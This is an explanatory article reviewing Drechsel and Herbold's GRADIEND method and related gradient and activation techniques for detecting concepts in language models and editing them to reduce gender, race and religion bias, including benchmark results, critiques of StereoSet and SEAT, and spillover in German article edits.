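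Words of several tokens are another complication. In a masked model, each token can be masked and included in the loss. In next-word models, the loss includes only the first token, which may be just one or two letters of a long word. This particularly affects Llama models, because they split many of the words for race and religion. Drechsel and Herbold suspect that it weakened those features. They suggest computing a gradient for each token and averaging the results, but leave this to future work.

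Next-word models are also at a disadvantage when the deciding word comes after the gap. For example, a German article depends on the gender of the noun after it, which the model hasn't processed yet. Drechsel and colleagues therefore added a small classifier that averages the model's states at the three or five positions after the gap and predicts which of the six articles fills it. They kept the model's weights fixed while training the classifier, so that the gradients would describe the original model.

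### Three signals and two estimators

Neither the average nor the encoder-decoder requires parameter gradients. Both can take any list of numbers that differs between the factual and the alternative target. In the 2026 comparison, Drechsel and Herbold combine each of them with three signals, which gives six methods:

| Signal | Contrastive mean | Encoder-decoder | What the edit changes |
|---|---|---|---|
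| Activation values | CAA | ACTIEND | Activations |
| Activation gradients | CAGA | AGIEND | Activations |
| Parameter gradients | CGA | GRADIEND | Weights |

Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) is a steering method from 2024, and GRADIEND dates from 2025. Drechsel and Herbold added the other four methods to separate the effects of the signal, the estimator and the location of the edit. Comparing the two methods in the same row shows the effect of training an encoder and decoder instead of averaging.

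Drechsel and Herbold note that PPLM (2020) and COLD-Steer already use activation gradients to control a model while it runs, whereas CAGA and AGIEND turn the gradients of many contrasts into one reusable direction.

Of the six methods, CAA was best at detection and CGA at intervention, so Drechsel and Herbold tried a hybrid, HYBRIEND. Its encoder takes activations as input, and its decoder learns to reproduce contrasts of parameter gradients. Across five models and eight tasks, it generally did better than the three other encoder-decoders at both detection and intervention, but it didn't consistently beat the plain averages.

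### What it costs

The main practical difficulty is the size of the gradients. At four bytes per entry, one parameter gradient of BERT takes up roughly 400 megabytes. Drechsel and Herbold stored about 270 gigabytes of gradients just to monitor the training of BERT's gender feature. Training one gender feature took from 3.5 hours for a reduced version of BERT to 24 hours for a Llama model with 3 billion weights on three high-end graphics processors.

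The software package therefore lets users prune, or discard, most of the entries. Before training, it averages the gradients of a few examples and keeps only the entries with the largest absolute values. After training, it ranks the remaining entries by the learned parameters and prunes again. Drechsel and Herbold's sample code keeps 10% of the entries before training and 1% of those afterwards. For BERT, this reduces 100 million entries to 10 million and then to about 100,000.

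Drechsel and Herbold tested pruning before training on one feature, the contrast between the feminine and masculine German articles in the nominative. It cut memory use to about a third. Training time fell less, because the software still has to compute the full gradient before discarding most of it. Detection and the effect of the edits stayed stable until the pruning became very aggressive. With 1% of the entries kept, most settings recovered at least 90% of the 1,000 weights that the feature changes most without pruning. Using more than eight examples to choose the entries helped little. The test covered only one feature and one random seed, and they call the default settings they derive from it provisional.

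The 2026 comparison measured time and memory for the gender task on GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. The encoder-decoders always took longer than the corresponding averages, and the gap was especially wide for the two kinds of gradient. Methods based on parameter gradients needed much more memory than those based on activations. The sparse autoencoders needed no new training, but searching their large dictionaries in every layer of Llama also took a long time.

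For GRADIEND, Drechsel and Herbold kept 10% of the entries on the two smallest models and 1% on the other eight, using 16 examples to choose them. CGA used the full gradient on the two smallest models and the same 1% as GRADIEND on the rest. On the larger models, CGA is therefore the steepest direction only among edits limited to those weights.

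## How well do gradient features detect a concept?

Drechsel and Herbold first tested GRADIEND as a detector on seven models: two sizes of BERT, its relatives DistilBERT and RoBERTa, GPT-2, and two versions of LLaMA-3.2-3B, one trained to follow instructions. For each model they trained one feature for gender, three for pairs of races (Asian, Black and White) and three for pairs of religions (Christian, Jewish and Muslim). They labelled each feature's two classes +1 and −1, ran the encoder on sentences kept out of training, and measured how closely its output followed the labels.

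The measure is the Pearson correlation between the output and the labels, multiplied by 100. A value of 100 means a perfect positive linear relation, and 0 means none. Averaged over the seven models, the value was 97.8 for gender and 95.1 over all pairs.

A useful detector must also give values near zero when a text has nothing to do with the concept. Drechsel and Herbold therefore added neutral examples with the label 0. Some were sentences without gendered, racial or religious words, and others were the original sentences with an unrelated word masked. The averages fell to 87.5 for gender and 86.2 over all pairs. For gender, GPT-2 fell only from 100.0 to 98.4, while the smaller BERT fell from 95.7 to 71.3 and the larger one from 90.8 to 66.0. The two BERT features separate "he" from "she" well but are much less reliable at recognising that a word has no gender.

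The two LLaMA models had correlations of about 99 on gender without the neutral examples. They did worse on race and religion, with correlations of 78.6 and 71.4 for Christian against Muslim. This is probably because LLaMA splits many of the religious words into several tokens.

Drechsel and Herbold also gave the encoders texts from the class that each pair leaves out. The features for Black against White often put Asian texts on the Black side, behaving like features for White against everyone else. A pairwise feature has only one axis, so texts from any other class must also fall somewhere on it. A value near the "Black" end therefore doesn't establish that a text is about Black people.

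These tests didn't compare gradients with any other method, so they can't show whether gradients are a good signal for detection. Answering that requires the 2026 comparison.

### Fifteen tasks and ten models

Drechsel and Herbold built the comparison from 15 tasks in five families. Each task asks for a missing word whose class the detector should recognise:

| Family | Tasks | Example | Right word |
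|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | gender, emotion, race, religion | "I am so unbelievably ___" | excited (positive) |
| Factual | a city's continent, country or language | "Pilibhit is a city in the continent of ___" | Asia |
| Language | English, French or German | "he quietly reads about a famous ___" | book (English) |
| Grammatical | number and person of pronouns | "___ may also omit material" | They (third person) |
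| Algorithmic | five small puzzles | "key5 = white; k20 = green; key5 = ___" | white |

All ten models predict the next word. They range from Pythia-70M, with 70 million weights, to Qwen-3.5-9B, with 9 billion, and include GPT-2 and models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. Drechsel and Herbold chose models for which other researchers had already trained sparse autoencoders, so they could include the autoencoders as a reference.

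All methods use the same split of the data. They build features from the training part, choose settings such as the layer and the threshold on the validation part, and use the test part only for the final scores. For the datasets they split themselves, Drechsel and Herbold used 80, 10 and 10 per cent and, where they could, put each underlying item in only one part. For example, a city in the training data doesn't reappear in the test data, though the answer "Asia" does, because there are only three continents to choose from.

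The neutral examples vary in difficulty. For gender and the puzzles, they are ordinary English text. For the factual tasks, they are prompts about cities that ask for a different attribute, so the detector can't succeed by recognising the format. For language identification, they are sentences in Spanish, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese.

### A score set by the worst result

A detector can separate "she" from "he" perfectly and still confuse both with neutral words, as the BERT features showed. The benchmark's detection score guards against this by taking the lowest of four numbers:

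$$\text{Det} = \min\{\text{AUC}_n,\ \text{AUC}_o,\ \text{Spec}_n,\ \text{Excl}\}$$

$\text{AUC}_n$ is the probability that a random example of the target class scores higher than a random neutral example, so guessing gives 0.5. $\text{AUC}_o$ is the same probability with examples from another class of the concept in place of neutral ones, using the hardest class if there are several. The other two numbers depend on a threshold. $\text{Spec}_n$ is the share of neutral examples that the threshold rejects, and Excl is the share it rejects from the hardest other class. None of the four numbers measures the share of target examples that the threshold catches, but that share influences where Drechsel and Herbold set the threshold.

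For CGA on GPT-2's gender task, the four numbers are 0.994, 1.000, 0.972 and 1.000. The score is the lowest of the four, 0.972, because the feature wrongly accepts nearly 3% of neutral examples. An average would have made this error harder to see, since two of the results are perfect.

With more than two classes, Drechsel and Herbold take the lowest criterion value for each class in each pair and then average these minima. Suppose one pair has the values 0.9 and 0.5 on two criteria, and another pair has 0.5 and 0.9. Each criterion averages 0.7, but the score is 0.5 because both minima are 0.5. On language identification with GPT-2, CGA's four criteria average between 0.63 and 0.66, but its score is only 0.519. CGA does somewhat better than guessing on average, but it is seriously weak on at least one criterion in nearly every pair.

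### Activation values detect best

CAA, the contrastive mean of activation values, was the strongest detector overall. It also ranked first in a Bayesian analysis that treated each combination of model and task as one observation. The gradient methods ranked below CAA as detectors but gave stronger interventions.

The table shows detection scores multiplied by 100. The first three numeric columns are for GPT-2. The last is the average over five models and eight tasks on which Drechsel and Herbold also tested a logistic probe, an ordinary classifier trained on activations.

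| Method | Signal | Gender | Emotion | Language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe | Activation values | 100.0 | 89.4 | 96.3 | 95.5 |
| CAA | Activation values | 100.0 | 84.3 | 96.0 | 93.8 |
| CAGA | Activation gradients | 100.0 | 97.2 | 57.1 | 87.7 |
| CGA | Parameter gradients | 97.2 | 82.3 | 51.9 | 87.3 |
| AGIEND | Activation gradients | 100.0 | 95.5 | 67.6 | 81.8 |
| GRADIEND | Parameter gradients | 99.5 | 88.4 | 51.0 | 78.9 |
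| ACTIEND | Activation values | 85.1 | 66.3 | 58.3 | 74.4 |

Nearly every method detects gender easily, so success on it is weak evidence about which signal is better. The methods differ far more on language identification, where CAA scores 96.0 on GPT-2, CGA 51.9 and GRADIEND 51.0. The advantage of activation values also depends on how a method uses them, since ACTIEND, which trains an encoder and decoder on the same signal as CAA, has the lowest average in the table.

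The language task may be hard for gradients because the pair of contrasted words changes between sentences, for example from "book" and its French translation to "house" and its German translation. An average keeps only what these pairs have in common, which may be little. The gender task contrasts the same two pronouns in every sentence, so it always involves the same pair of word vectors. Another possible reason is that the gradient covers only the first token of each word, while CAA averages the activations over all of that word's tokens. On Qwen-3.5-2B, however, CGA scored 92.0 on the language task, not far below CAA's 98.3.

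### One layer or all of them

Much of the contrastive means' accuracy depends on the choice of layer. Drechsel and Herbold tested these methods and the sparse autoencoders with all layers together and with the single layer that did best on the validation data. On the test data, the single layer scored higher in 83.7% of comparisons and raised the detection score by 0.137 on average. The average gain was 0.207 for CAGA, 0.143 for CGA and 0.095 for CAA. It was only 0.053 for sparse autoencoders, where the single layer scored higher in 57% of comparisons.

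A likely explanation is that layers with little information about the concept add noise to the combined score. This may partly explain why GRADIEND and the other encoder-decoders, which always used all layers, scored lower. It does not explain why activation values outperformed gradients, because they also did so when all layers were used.

The logistic probe scored slightly higher than CAA on average, 95.5 against 93.8. This is expected because a probe can correct for activations that vary together within each class. On GPT-2's key-value puzzle, however, the probe scored 65.0 and CAA 75.7. The probe also often had almost no effect when used as a steering direction, despite its higher average detection score.

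Drechsel and Herbold also tried ReFT-r1, a method that learns a steering direction by training the model towards target words. It had done well in AxBench but generally did poorly on this stricter score. On GPT-2's gender task, for example, it scored 78.8. They suggest this may be because the method isn't explicitly trained to tell the target class from the others.

### Does the score reflect the word or the concept?

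To score the Alice sentence for gender with a gradient, we have to use "she" as the target in the loss and then check whether the resulting gradient looks female. The detector may therefore only be recovering the gender we supplied in the target.

A simple case shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose "he" and "she" are the only words with any probability. With $z$ for the logits, as before, the two gradients are

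$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{she}} = p_{\text{he}}\,\nabla_\theta(z_{\text{he}} - z_{\text{she}}), \qquad \nabla_\theta L_{\text{he}} = -p_{\text{she}}\,\nabla_\theta(z_{\text{he}} - z_{\text{she}})$$

The gradients for the "she" and "he" versions of a sentence point in exactly opposite directions. CGA's cosine score ignores gradient length, so swapping the pronoun changes only the sign of the score. If the Alice sentence scores 0.4 with "she", it scores −0.4 with "he". The same holds for a sentence about Carl. As long as a sentence's gradient for the logit gap roughly agrees with the average over all sentences, the sign of the score depends only on the pronoun, whoever the sentence is about.

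The structure of a layer's gradient leads to the same conclusion. Near the output, the backward signal is almost the same in every sentence, so the contrastive mean is roughly that signal times the average input. Because this average includes sentences about both Alice and Carl, it keeps what their inputs share and loses most of what distinguishes them. Context can have more influence in lower layers.

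In Drechsel and Herbold's gendered test examples for the GRADIEND gender encoder, the masked pronoun always matched the name, so these examples can't establish whether the feature scores the gender of the masked word or measures whether the text as a whole involves gender. Their neutral examples are more informative. When "vision" is the masked word in the Alice sentence, the expected value is zero even though the text still contains a woman's name. Most neutral examples did score near zero, so the feature scores the gender of the masked word.

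That leaves open whether the feature has picked up two particular words or something that other words share. To find out, Drechsel and Herbold ran the gender encoders on Wikipedia articles with other words masked: "woman" and "man", "girl" and "boy", "mother" and "father", "daughter" and "son". They used 1,000 texts for each word. The articles averaged about 400 words, compared with 17 for the training sentences.

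"He" and "she" remained well separated in this new kind of text. For the two BERT models and DistilBERT, the other pairs separated too, although more examples landed near zero. Drechsel and Herbold suggest that this is because few words can replace a pronoun, while "woman" can often be replaced by "girl" or "person". The pairs were less separated for GPT-2 and the LLaMA models. For the instruction-trained LLaMA, all the values also shifted towards the male end, so a threshold at zero would misclassify many female words. RoBERTa's feature seemed to cover only "he" and "she", even though its correlation on the original test was 100.0. A feature can therefore score almost perfectly on the training words but have learned little beyond them.

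### Words the feature has never met

Sentiment allows a stricter test because many words express it. Drechsel and Herbold used sentiment to demonstrate their software package. They collected tweets containing adjectives that a published lexicon lists as positive or negative, and kept the ten most frequent adjectives of each kind. They split the data by word, with 60% of the words for training, 20% for validation and 20% for the final test. In that test, an encoder trained on BERT had to distinguish positive from negative adjectives that had never been targets in its training.

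The feature separated the training words clearly and the held-out words less clearly, though the separation was still visible. "Late", "sick" and "tired" got less negative values than other negative words, perhaps because the model associates them less strongly with negative sentiment. The separation of held-out words suggests that the feature captures more than a list of adjectives. But the test is small. With ten words per class, a held-out fifth is only two words, so one unusual word can change the result.

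The benchmark's emotion task uses the same sentiment data, again with held-out words, but CAA no longer leads. In the smaller comparison, CAGA scored higher than CAA on all five models, and CGA scored higher than CAA on three. On Gemma-2-2B, CGA reached 99.1 and CAA 90.4. Part of CAA's advantage on other tasks may therefore come from recognising words that were already used to build its features. Emotion was also one of the two hardest tasks overall, and some features detected one kind of emotion much better than the other, so the comparison is less certain than the averages suggest.

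The key-value puzzle removes any link between word and class. In "key5 = white; k20 = green; key5 = ___", "white" is the right value, but in another example it could be the wrong one. None of the colours, animals and objects used as values appear in both the training and test data, so a detector that had memorised words would fail. CGA still scored 95.3 on Qwen-3.5-2B, 99.9 on Gemma-2-2B and 100.0 on Mistral-7B, about the same as CAA. Its contrasts must share something that doesn't depend on the particular values, such as the weights that look up a key. On Pythia-70M, both methods scored near or below chance, possibly because a model that small can't solve the puzzle reliably.

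The target word determines much of a gradient feature's score, but the feature can still generalize to new words. How well it generalizes varies by model and concept, and measuring this requires testing on words outside the training set.

### Detecting a concept before the word appears

Activation methods also depend on the word. In the benchmark, CAA and the logistic probe use the activations at the filled-in word. When Drechsel and Herbold selected sparse autoencoder features just before the word instead of at it, detection got worse on all ten models.

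A gradient method has no target until the next word appears, which limits its use as a monitor to warn that a model is about to express a concept. One could compute a gradient for each likely next word, but each would require another backward pass, and the score would depend heavily on the word chosen. The model's probabilities already show which word is likely to come next.

Using only the most likely word as the target has another problem. If the model is very confident, the gradient for that word is so small that its direction may depend on the tiny probabilities of other words.

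A monitor that must act before the word appears needs a feature trained on activations from that earlier position. The benchmark's contrasts can't be used to train such a feature. Training it would require comparing different texts, such as sentences about Alice and sentences about Carl, which gives less control over the context.

Timing is not an obstacle for text that already exists, and one can score each word in turn. However, a gradient method needs a backward pass for every word it scores, while CAA needs only the activations the model computes as it processes the text. Drechsel and Herbold themselves recommend CAA for detecting a concept chosen in advance.

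## Does editing a gender, race or religion feature reduce social bias?

Drechsel and Herbold wanted a gender feature that could tell "she" from "he", and they also hoped that changing a model along that feature would weaken stereotypes like the one about male professors. In the GRADIEND paper, they compared their edits with seven existing debiasing methods, which try to reduce a model's social biases. For gender, they edited each of their seven models in three ways, making a balanced version, one that favours women and one that favours men.

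### Choosing one edit out of 240

A GRADIEND edit adds $\alpha\,\text{dec}(h)$ to the weights, which requires choosing the feature value $h$ and the step size $\alpha$. Drechsel and Herbold tried 15 values of $h$ with 16 values of $\alpha$. They looked for a model that gives both classes similar probabilities, keeps both probabilities high, and predicts neutral text about as well as before.

To test BERT and similar models for gender, they had GPT-4o write 500 stereotyped sentences with a gap for a name, such as "My friend, ___, loves taking care of babies." Let $P_t(F)$ be the total probability that the model gives to female names in sentence $t$, and $P_t(M)$ the total for male names. A name like Skyler counts partly towards each. The score for a balanced model is

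$$\text{LMS}\cdot\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\bigl(1-|P_t(F)-P_t(M)|\bigr)\bigl(P_t(F)+P_t(M)\bigr)$$

where $T$ is the set of sentences and LMS, the language modelling score, is here the model's accuracy at filling gaps in neutral text.

If female names get a probability of 0.5 and male names 0.1, the sentence contributes 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, leaving LMS aside. If both get 0.3, it contributes 0.6. If both get 0.01, it contributes only 0.02, so an edit can't score well by making the model avoid names. The formula also compares the genders within each sentence, so a bias towards women in a sentence about looking after babies isn't cancelled out by a bias towards men in one about playing video games. As a side effect, raising both probabilities from 0.3 to 0.4 improves the score, although the balance was already perfect.

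For the version that favours women, the product inside the sum is $(1-P_t(M))\,P_t(F)$, and for the other version the letters change places.

The resulting grid looks almost the same after a half-turn around its centre. Because the decoder is linear, reversing the signs of both $h$ and $\alpha$ leaves the $w_d$ part of the edit unchanged, so the two edits differ only by $2\alpha b_d$. This difference matters less as $h$ gets larger. In BERT's grid, edits made the model favour men when $h$ and $\alpha$ had the same sign and women when the signs were opposite.

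The symmetry breaks down when $h$ is near zero. At $h = 0$, the edit is $b_d$ alone, and Drechsel and Herbold found that this vector was a suitable direction for debiasing BERT. At moderate step sizes, BERT still predicted neutral text well across a broad region of the grid, but stronger edits made these predictions worse.

### Two tests of bias and seven rival methods

The main test is StereoSet, a 2021 collection of crowdsourced examples about gender, profession, race and religion. An example can be a sentence with a gap and three candidate words, one that fits a stereotype, one that contradicts it and one that is unrelated (*StereoDetect*, 2025). For "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the words might be "soft", "determined" and "fish". The stereotype score is the percentage of examples in which the model ranks the stereotypical word above the contradicting one, and 50 is ideal. StereoSet's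 own language modelling score is the percentage of cases in which the model ranks a meaningful word above the unrelated one.

SEAT, the Sentence Encoder Association Test, compares the vectors that a model computes for whole sentences. For example, it tests whether sentences with male names lie closer to sentences about careers than sentences with female names do. A score of zero means no difference. Drechsel and Herbold average the absolute values of six such scores for gender, seven for race and four for religion.

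They also checked for damage using GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language understanding tasks. The smaller models were trained further on each task before the test, which could repair some of the damage from an edit.

The rival methods work as follows:

| Method | What it does | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| CDA | Trains the model further on text in which words like "he" and "she" have changed places | Weights |
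| Dropout | Trains the model further while switching off more of the network at random | Weights |
| INLP | Trains linear classifiers to predict gender from the model's vectors, and removes the directions they use | Output vectors |
| RLACE, LEACE | Remove such directions with more compact projections than INLP | Output vectors |
| SentenceDebias | Finds a bias subspace from pairs of sentences with swapped words and subtracts it | Output vectors |
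| Self-Debias | Runs the model with and without a prefix that encourages bias, and marks down words that the prefix favours | Word probabilities |

Five of these methods come from an earlier comparison by Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*. The survey explains that Self-Debias has no SEAT or GLUE result because it changes only the text a model generates and leaves its internal vectors unchanged.

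### Gender

Debiasing methods' results vary widely between models, so Drechsel and Herbold ranked the versions of each model on each test, converted the ranks to proportions and averaged them over the seven models. A higher value means less measured bias relative to the other versions. The last three columns give the average change from the unedited model, in percentage points.

| Version | Mean rank | StereoSet rank | SEAT rank | StereoSet LMS | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
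|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRADIEND + INLP | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.84 | −0.39 | −0.47 | −1.72 |
| INLP | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.72 | +0.10 | +0.13 | −0.82 |
| SentenceDebias | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.72 | −0.52 | −0.44 | −0.08 |
| GRADIEND, balanced | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.42 | −0.73 | 0.00 | −0.63 |
| CDA | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.45 | +0.23 | +0.45 | +1.37 |
| GRADIEND, favouring women | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.21 | −0.75 | −0.09 | +0.41 |
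| GRADIEND, favouring men | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.44 | −0.33 | +0.94 | −0.35 |
| Unedited model | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.23 | – | – | – |

GRADIEND combined with INLP ranked first by a clear margin. Combining INLP with CDA (0.75) or Dropout (0.71) also helped, so part of the benefit may come from pairing any change to the weights with a correction to the output vectors. Adding GRADIEND raised INLP's rank the most, but lowered the SuperGLUE score by 1.72 points.

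GRADIEND ranked highest among single methods that change the weights, and in their conference slides Drechsel and Herbold call it the strongest weight-changing approach to gender debiasing. But its lead over CDA is only 0.02, and CDA's figures leave out the two LLaMA models. CDA also did slightly better on all three measures of language ability. The comparison doesn't include PCGU, an earlier debiasing method that also uses contrasting gradients. INLP beat both GRADIEND and CDA, but like activation steering, it needs extra code whenever the model runs.

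Ranks don't show how large the improvements are. The balanced edit lowered BERT's stereotype score from 61.2 to 60.5, DistilBERT's from 59.2 to 58.9, RoBERTa's from 66.8 to 63.9 and GPT-2's from 62.7 to 59.1. The larger BERT improved most, from 61.3 to 55.7. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so only the larger BERT clearly improved. All five models still preferred stereotypes more often than not. Drechsel and Herbold comment that, with confidence intervals, the older debiasing methods look less effective than earlier research suggested. It is also unclear whether the balanced edit harms language understanding, because its average changes in GLUE and SuperGLUE are smaller than the margins of error for a single model.

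They also checked whether the edit depended on the names used in training. They asked the masked models whether a named person is a "woman" or a "man", with a gap for the answer. The results were similar for names that were and weren't used to train GRADIEND. In both BERT models, the balanced edit brought the average probabilities of "woman" and "man" close together, even though the original larger BERT tended to choose whichever word the question mentioned last. RoBERTa's edit worked for one word order and overshot for the other. These are averages over all names, so they don't show whether an edited model still gives "woman" a higher probability than "man" for a name like Alice.

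### Why do deliberately biased models look less biased?

The models edited to favour women or men have mean ranks of 0.36 and 0.32, well above the unedited model's 0.17. Drechsel and Herbold note that these ranks are close to the balanced version's and confirm with examples that the edits work as intended, but they don't explain the ranks.

The version that favours women and the version that favours men each do well on only one test, which the mean doesn't show. The version that favours women ranks 0.51 on StereoSet, as good as the balanced version, but 0.21 on SEAT, slightly below the unedited model. The version that favours men ranks 0.19 on StereoSet and 0.44 on SEAT. On BERT, the edit that favours women brought the stereotype score closer to the ideal than the balanced edit did (59.0 against 60.5), but worsened the SEAT value from 0.61 to 0.79.

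An edit can improve a model's StereoSet score without reducing its bias, because the score combines the results for all groups. For example, an unedited model might pick the stereotype in 31 of 50 examples about women and 31 of 50 about men, for a score of 62. An edit that makes the model apply words associated with women to everyone might change those counts to 45 for women and 5 for men. The score would then be 50, which is perfect, but the model would be more stereotyped about women and would have swapped one prejudice about men for another.

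Example predictions in an earlier version of the GRADIEND paper fit this account. Unedited BERT's top prediction after "Bob worked as a" was "carpenter", at 8.0%. With the edit that favours women, the top predictions for Bob were "waitress" at 12.4% and "nurse" at 10.8%. The same edit raised the probability of "waitress" after "Alice worked as a" from 11.1% to 46.6%. The balanced edit had the desired effect, making "teacher" the most likely job for both Alice (8.2%) and Bob (7.2%).

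In the larger BERT, part of the apparent reduction in bias also seems to come from the model becoming less sure about jobs in general. In the sentence "The woman worked as a ___", the balanced edit cut the probability of "nurse" from 25.7% to 5.0%, but the combined probability of the ten most likely words also fell, from about 68% to 24%. For "The man", the top ten came to include "killer" and "ghost".

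SEAT may have a similar weakness. It measures how differently a model's vectors relate to the two genders, so an edit that makes all sentences look more male could reduce the difference without making the model fair.

### Race and religion

The race and religion edits did less well. Ranks in the following table can be compared only within race or within religion, because each has its own set of competing versions.

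| Version | Mean rank | StereoSet rank | SEAT rank | StereoSet LMS | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race: unedited model | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.64 | – | – |
| Asian/White edit | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.36 | −5.45 | −2.76 |
| Asian/Black edit | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.25 | −8.14 | −2.79 |
| Black/White edit | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.40 | −0.09 | −0.95 |
| Religion: unedited model | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.42 | – | – |
| Christian/Jewish edit | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.43 | −0.38 | −2.16 |
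| Christian/Muslim edit | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.27 | −2.70 | −0.75 |
| Jewish/Muslim edit | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.25 | −0.78 | +0.39 |

No method, including GRADIEND, achieved a statistically significant improvement on SEAT for racial or religious bias. The Asian/Black edit has the same mean rank as the unedited model, but only because a large gain on StereoSet cancels a large loss on SEAT. The edit also lowered StereoSet's language modelling score by 8.14 points. Self-Debias had the highest mean rank for both race and religion, though it could be ranked only on StereoSet, and for religion it lowered the language modelling score by 9.60 points.

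A few individual edits did better than the averages. For example, the Asian/Black edit of GPT-2 and the Christian/Muslim edit of RoBERTa significantly reduced measured bias without significantly harming language modelling. GRADIEND was the only weight-changing method with any significant improvements here.

Drechsel and Herbold attribute the weaker averages to noisier training data for race and religion, and to editing only one pair of classes at a time. A Black/White edit, for example, doesn't address stereotypes about Asian people. They advise strict control of the data for editing a model, although looser data are enough for detection. They also trained only one feature per pair for race and religion, whereas for gender they kept the best of three runs.

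The training sentences may be another cause. One of them is "Cathedrals of the Roman Catholic ___ in Switzerland". "Church" is correct and "synagogue" is an error, so making the two words more equally likely reduces the model's knowledge and doesn't necessarily change what it assumes about Jewish people. The gender sentences have a milder form of this problem, since "she" is usually the right pronoun for Alice.

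### How much can the bias tests show?

Critics have found many faulty examples in StereoSet. Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) built a rival test called *CrowS-Pairs* and asked crowdworkers to check samples from both tests. The workers validated 80% of the CrowS-Pairs examples but only 62% of StereoSet's. This result favours the researchers' own test, but others have found similar problems. *Addressing Stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that StereoSet's religious targets include "Sanskrit", "Mecca" and "baptize", none of which is a religion.

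*BanStereoSet* (2024), a Bangla version of the test, corrected five kinds of fault that Blodgett and colleagues had described in 2021: 58 sentences compared unrelated groups or attributes, 47 had harmless or irrelevant stereotypes, 35 were awkwardly worded, 15 had answer options that didn't properly express a stereotype or its opposite, and 9 applied a stereotype about a broad group to a narrower one. A model that avoids the "stereotypical" answer in faulty sentences like these hasn't necessarily become fairer.

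StereoSet also covers these categories unevenly, with 149 target terms for race, 40 for gender and only 12 for religion, according to the survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025). With so few terms for religion, a few unusual ones can influence the score.

A model that chose at random would also score near 50. This may be what happened when Drechsel and Herbold trained the models further on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, without any debiasing. BERT's stereotype score fell from 61.2 to 48.6 and RoBERTa's from 66.8 to 50.3, far larger changes than their edits had produced. They interpret this as a debiasing effect. But RoBERTa's accuracy on the puzzles was 63.46%, the same as a model would get by always giving one answer. It had probably learned little about pronouns, and the training may have damaged its ability to predict words.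 The results don't include a language modelling score, which could have shown whether it did.

The best argument for the ranking is that StereoSet and SEAT have different weaknesses. StereoSet uses word probabilities and SEAT uses sentence vectors, so a flaw that inflates an edit's score on one test needn't inflate it on the other. GRADIEND with INLP ranked near the top on both tests across seven models, and a few bad examples in StereoSet can't easily explain that result.

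The tests are more useful in combination if an edit has to do well on each of them. If each model is scored by the lower of its two gender ranks, GRADIEND with INLP gets 0.84, the balanced edit 0.42, the edit that favours women 0.21, the edit that favours men 0.19, and the unedited model 0.11. The two deliberately biased edits score well below the balanced one. For race, the same rule puts the Asian/Black edit (0.25) about level with the unedited model (0.24).

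Adding more tests helps less if they resemble each other. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025), which studies why StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs give different results, notes that both rely on crowdworkers and on choices between stereotypical and contradicting text. Those two tests and SEAT don't involve decisions about people, so an employer who wanted to use an edited model to sort job applications would have to test it on job applications.

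## What else does the edit change?

A weight edit meant for "he" and "she" can change much else. The model may get worse at language in general, as it did after some of the race and religion edits. The edit may also affect related concepts, for example when an edit to one grammatical case changes another. An edited model may do well when tested on a single word but go wrong in a long answer, where it builds on words it has produced itself.

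The most detailed evidence on spillover comes from the study of German articles by Drechsel and colleagues.

### One article with three uses

German has six singular words for "the". The right one depends on the noun's gender and on its case, which marks its role in the sentence:

| | Nominative | Accusative | Dative | Genitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der | den | dem | des |
| Neuter | das | das | dem | des |
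| Feminine | die | die | der | der |

The German article "der" goes with a masculine subject ("der Hund schläft", the dog sleeps), a feminine noun in the dative ("mit der Katze", with the cat) and a feminine noun in the genitive ("das Ohr der Katze", the cat's ear). Drechsel and colleagues asked whether language models choose articles by rules of gender and case or have memorised which article tends to appear in which context.

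The test is to edit one use of an article and see what happens to the others. Suppose an edit replaces the feminine genitive "der" with the feminine accusative "die". If the model has a separate rule for the feminine genitive, nothing else should change. If it has a general rule for case, "des" should also change, to "den" for masculine nouns and "das" for neuter ones. Under either rule, "mit der Katze" and "der Hund schläft" should stay the same. If "die" becomes more likely there too, the edit has also affected grammatically unrelated uses of "der", which the study calls spillover.

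The study covers six models with 109 million to 3.2 billion weights. Four are German (GermanBERT, GBERT, ModernGBERT and GermanGPT-2) and two are multilingual (EuroBERT and Llama-3.2-3B). For each model, Drechsel and colleagues trained 19 GRADIEND features on sentences from German Wikipedia. Each feature contrasts two of the twelve combinations of gender and case, chosen to differ only in gender or only in case. The other ten combinations supplied the "do-not-change" examples.

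### How far the edits spread

For each edit, they chose the strength that raised the new article's probability most while keeping at least 99% of the model's score on text without articles. The table shows the results for GermanBERT. The last three columns give the new article's gain, in percentage points, in sentences where "der" is correct.

| Edit | Trained to replace "der" in the | Masculine nominative | Feminine genitive | Feminine dative |
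|---|---|---|---|---|
| der → die | masculine nominative | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| der → die | feminine dative | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| der → die | feminine genitive | 0.66 | 1.85 | 1.40 |
| der → dem | masculine nominative | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| der → dem | feminine dative | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| der → des | masculine nominative | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| der → des | feminine genitive | 0.25 | 3.70 | 0.08 |

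The clearest spillover is in the third row. The edit raised "die" by 1.85 points in the feminine genitive, its target, but also by 1.40 points in the feminine dative and 0.66 in the masculine nominative.

Most of the other changes are far below one point. Drechsel and colleagues measure their size with Cohen's d, which divides the change in the average by the spread of the individual values. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. For the changes in this table, d ranges from 0.04 to 0.55. All of them are statistically significant, but with thousands of test sentences, even a negligible change can be significant. In text without articles, d never exceeded 0.05, so the edits didn't simply make articles more likely in every gap.

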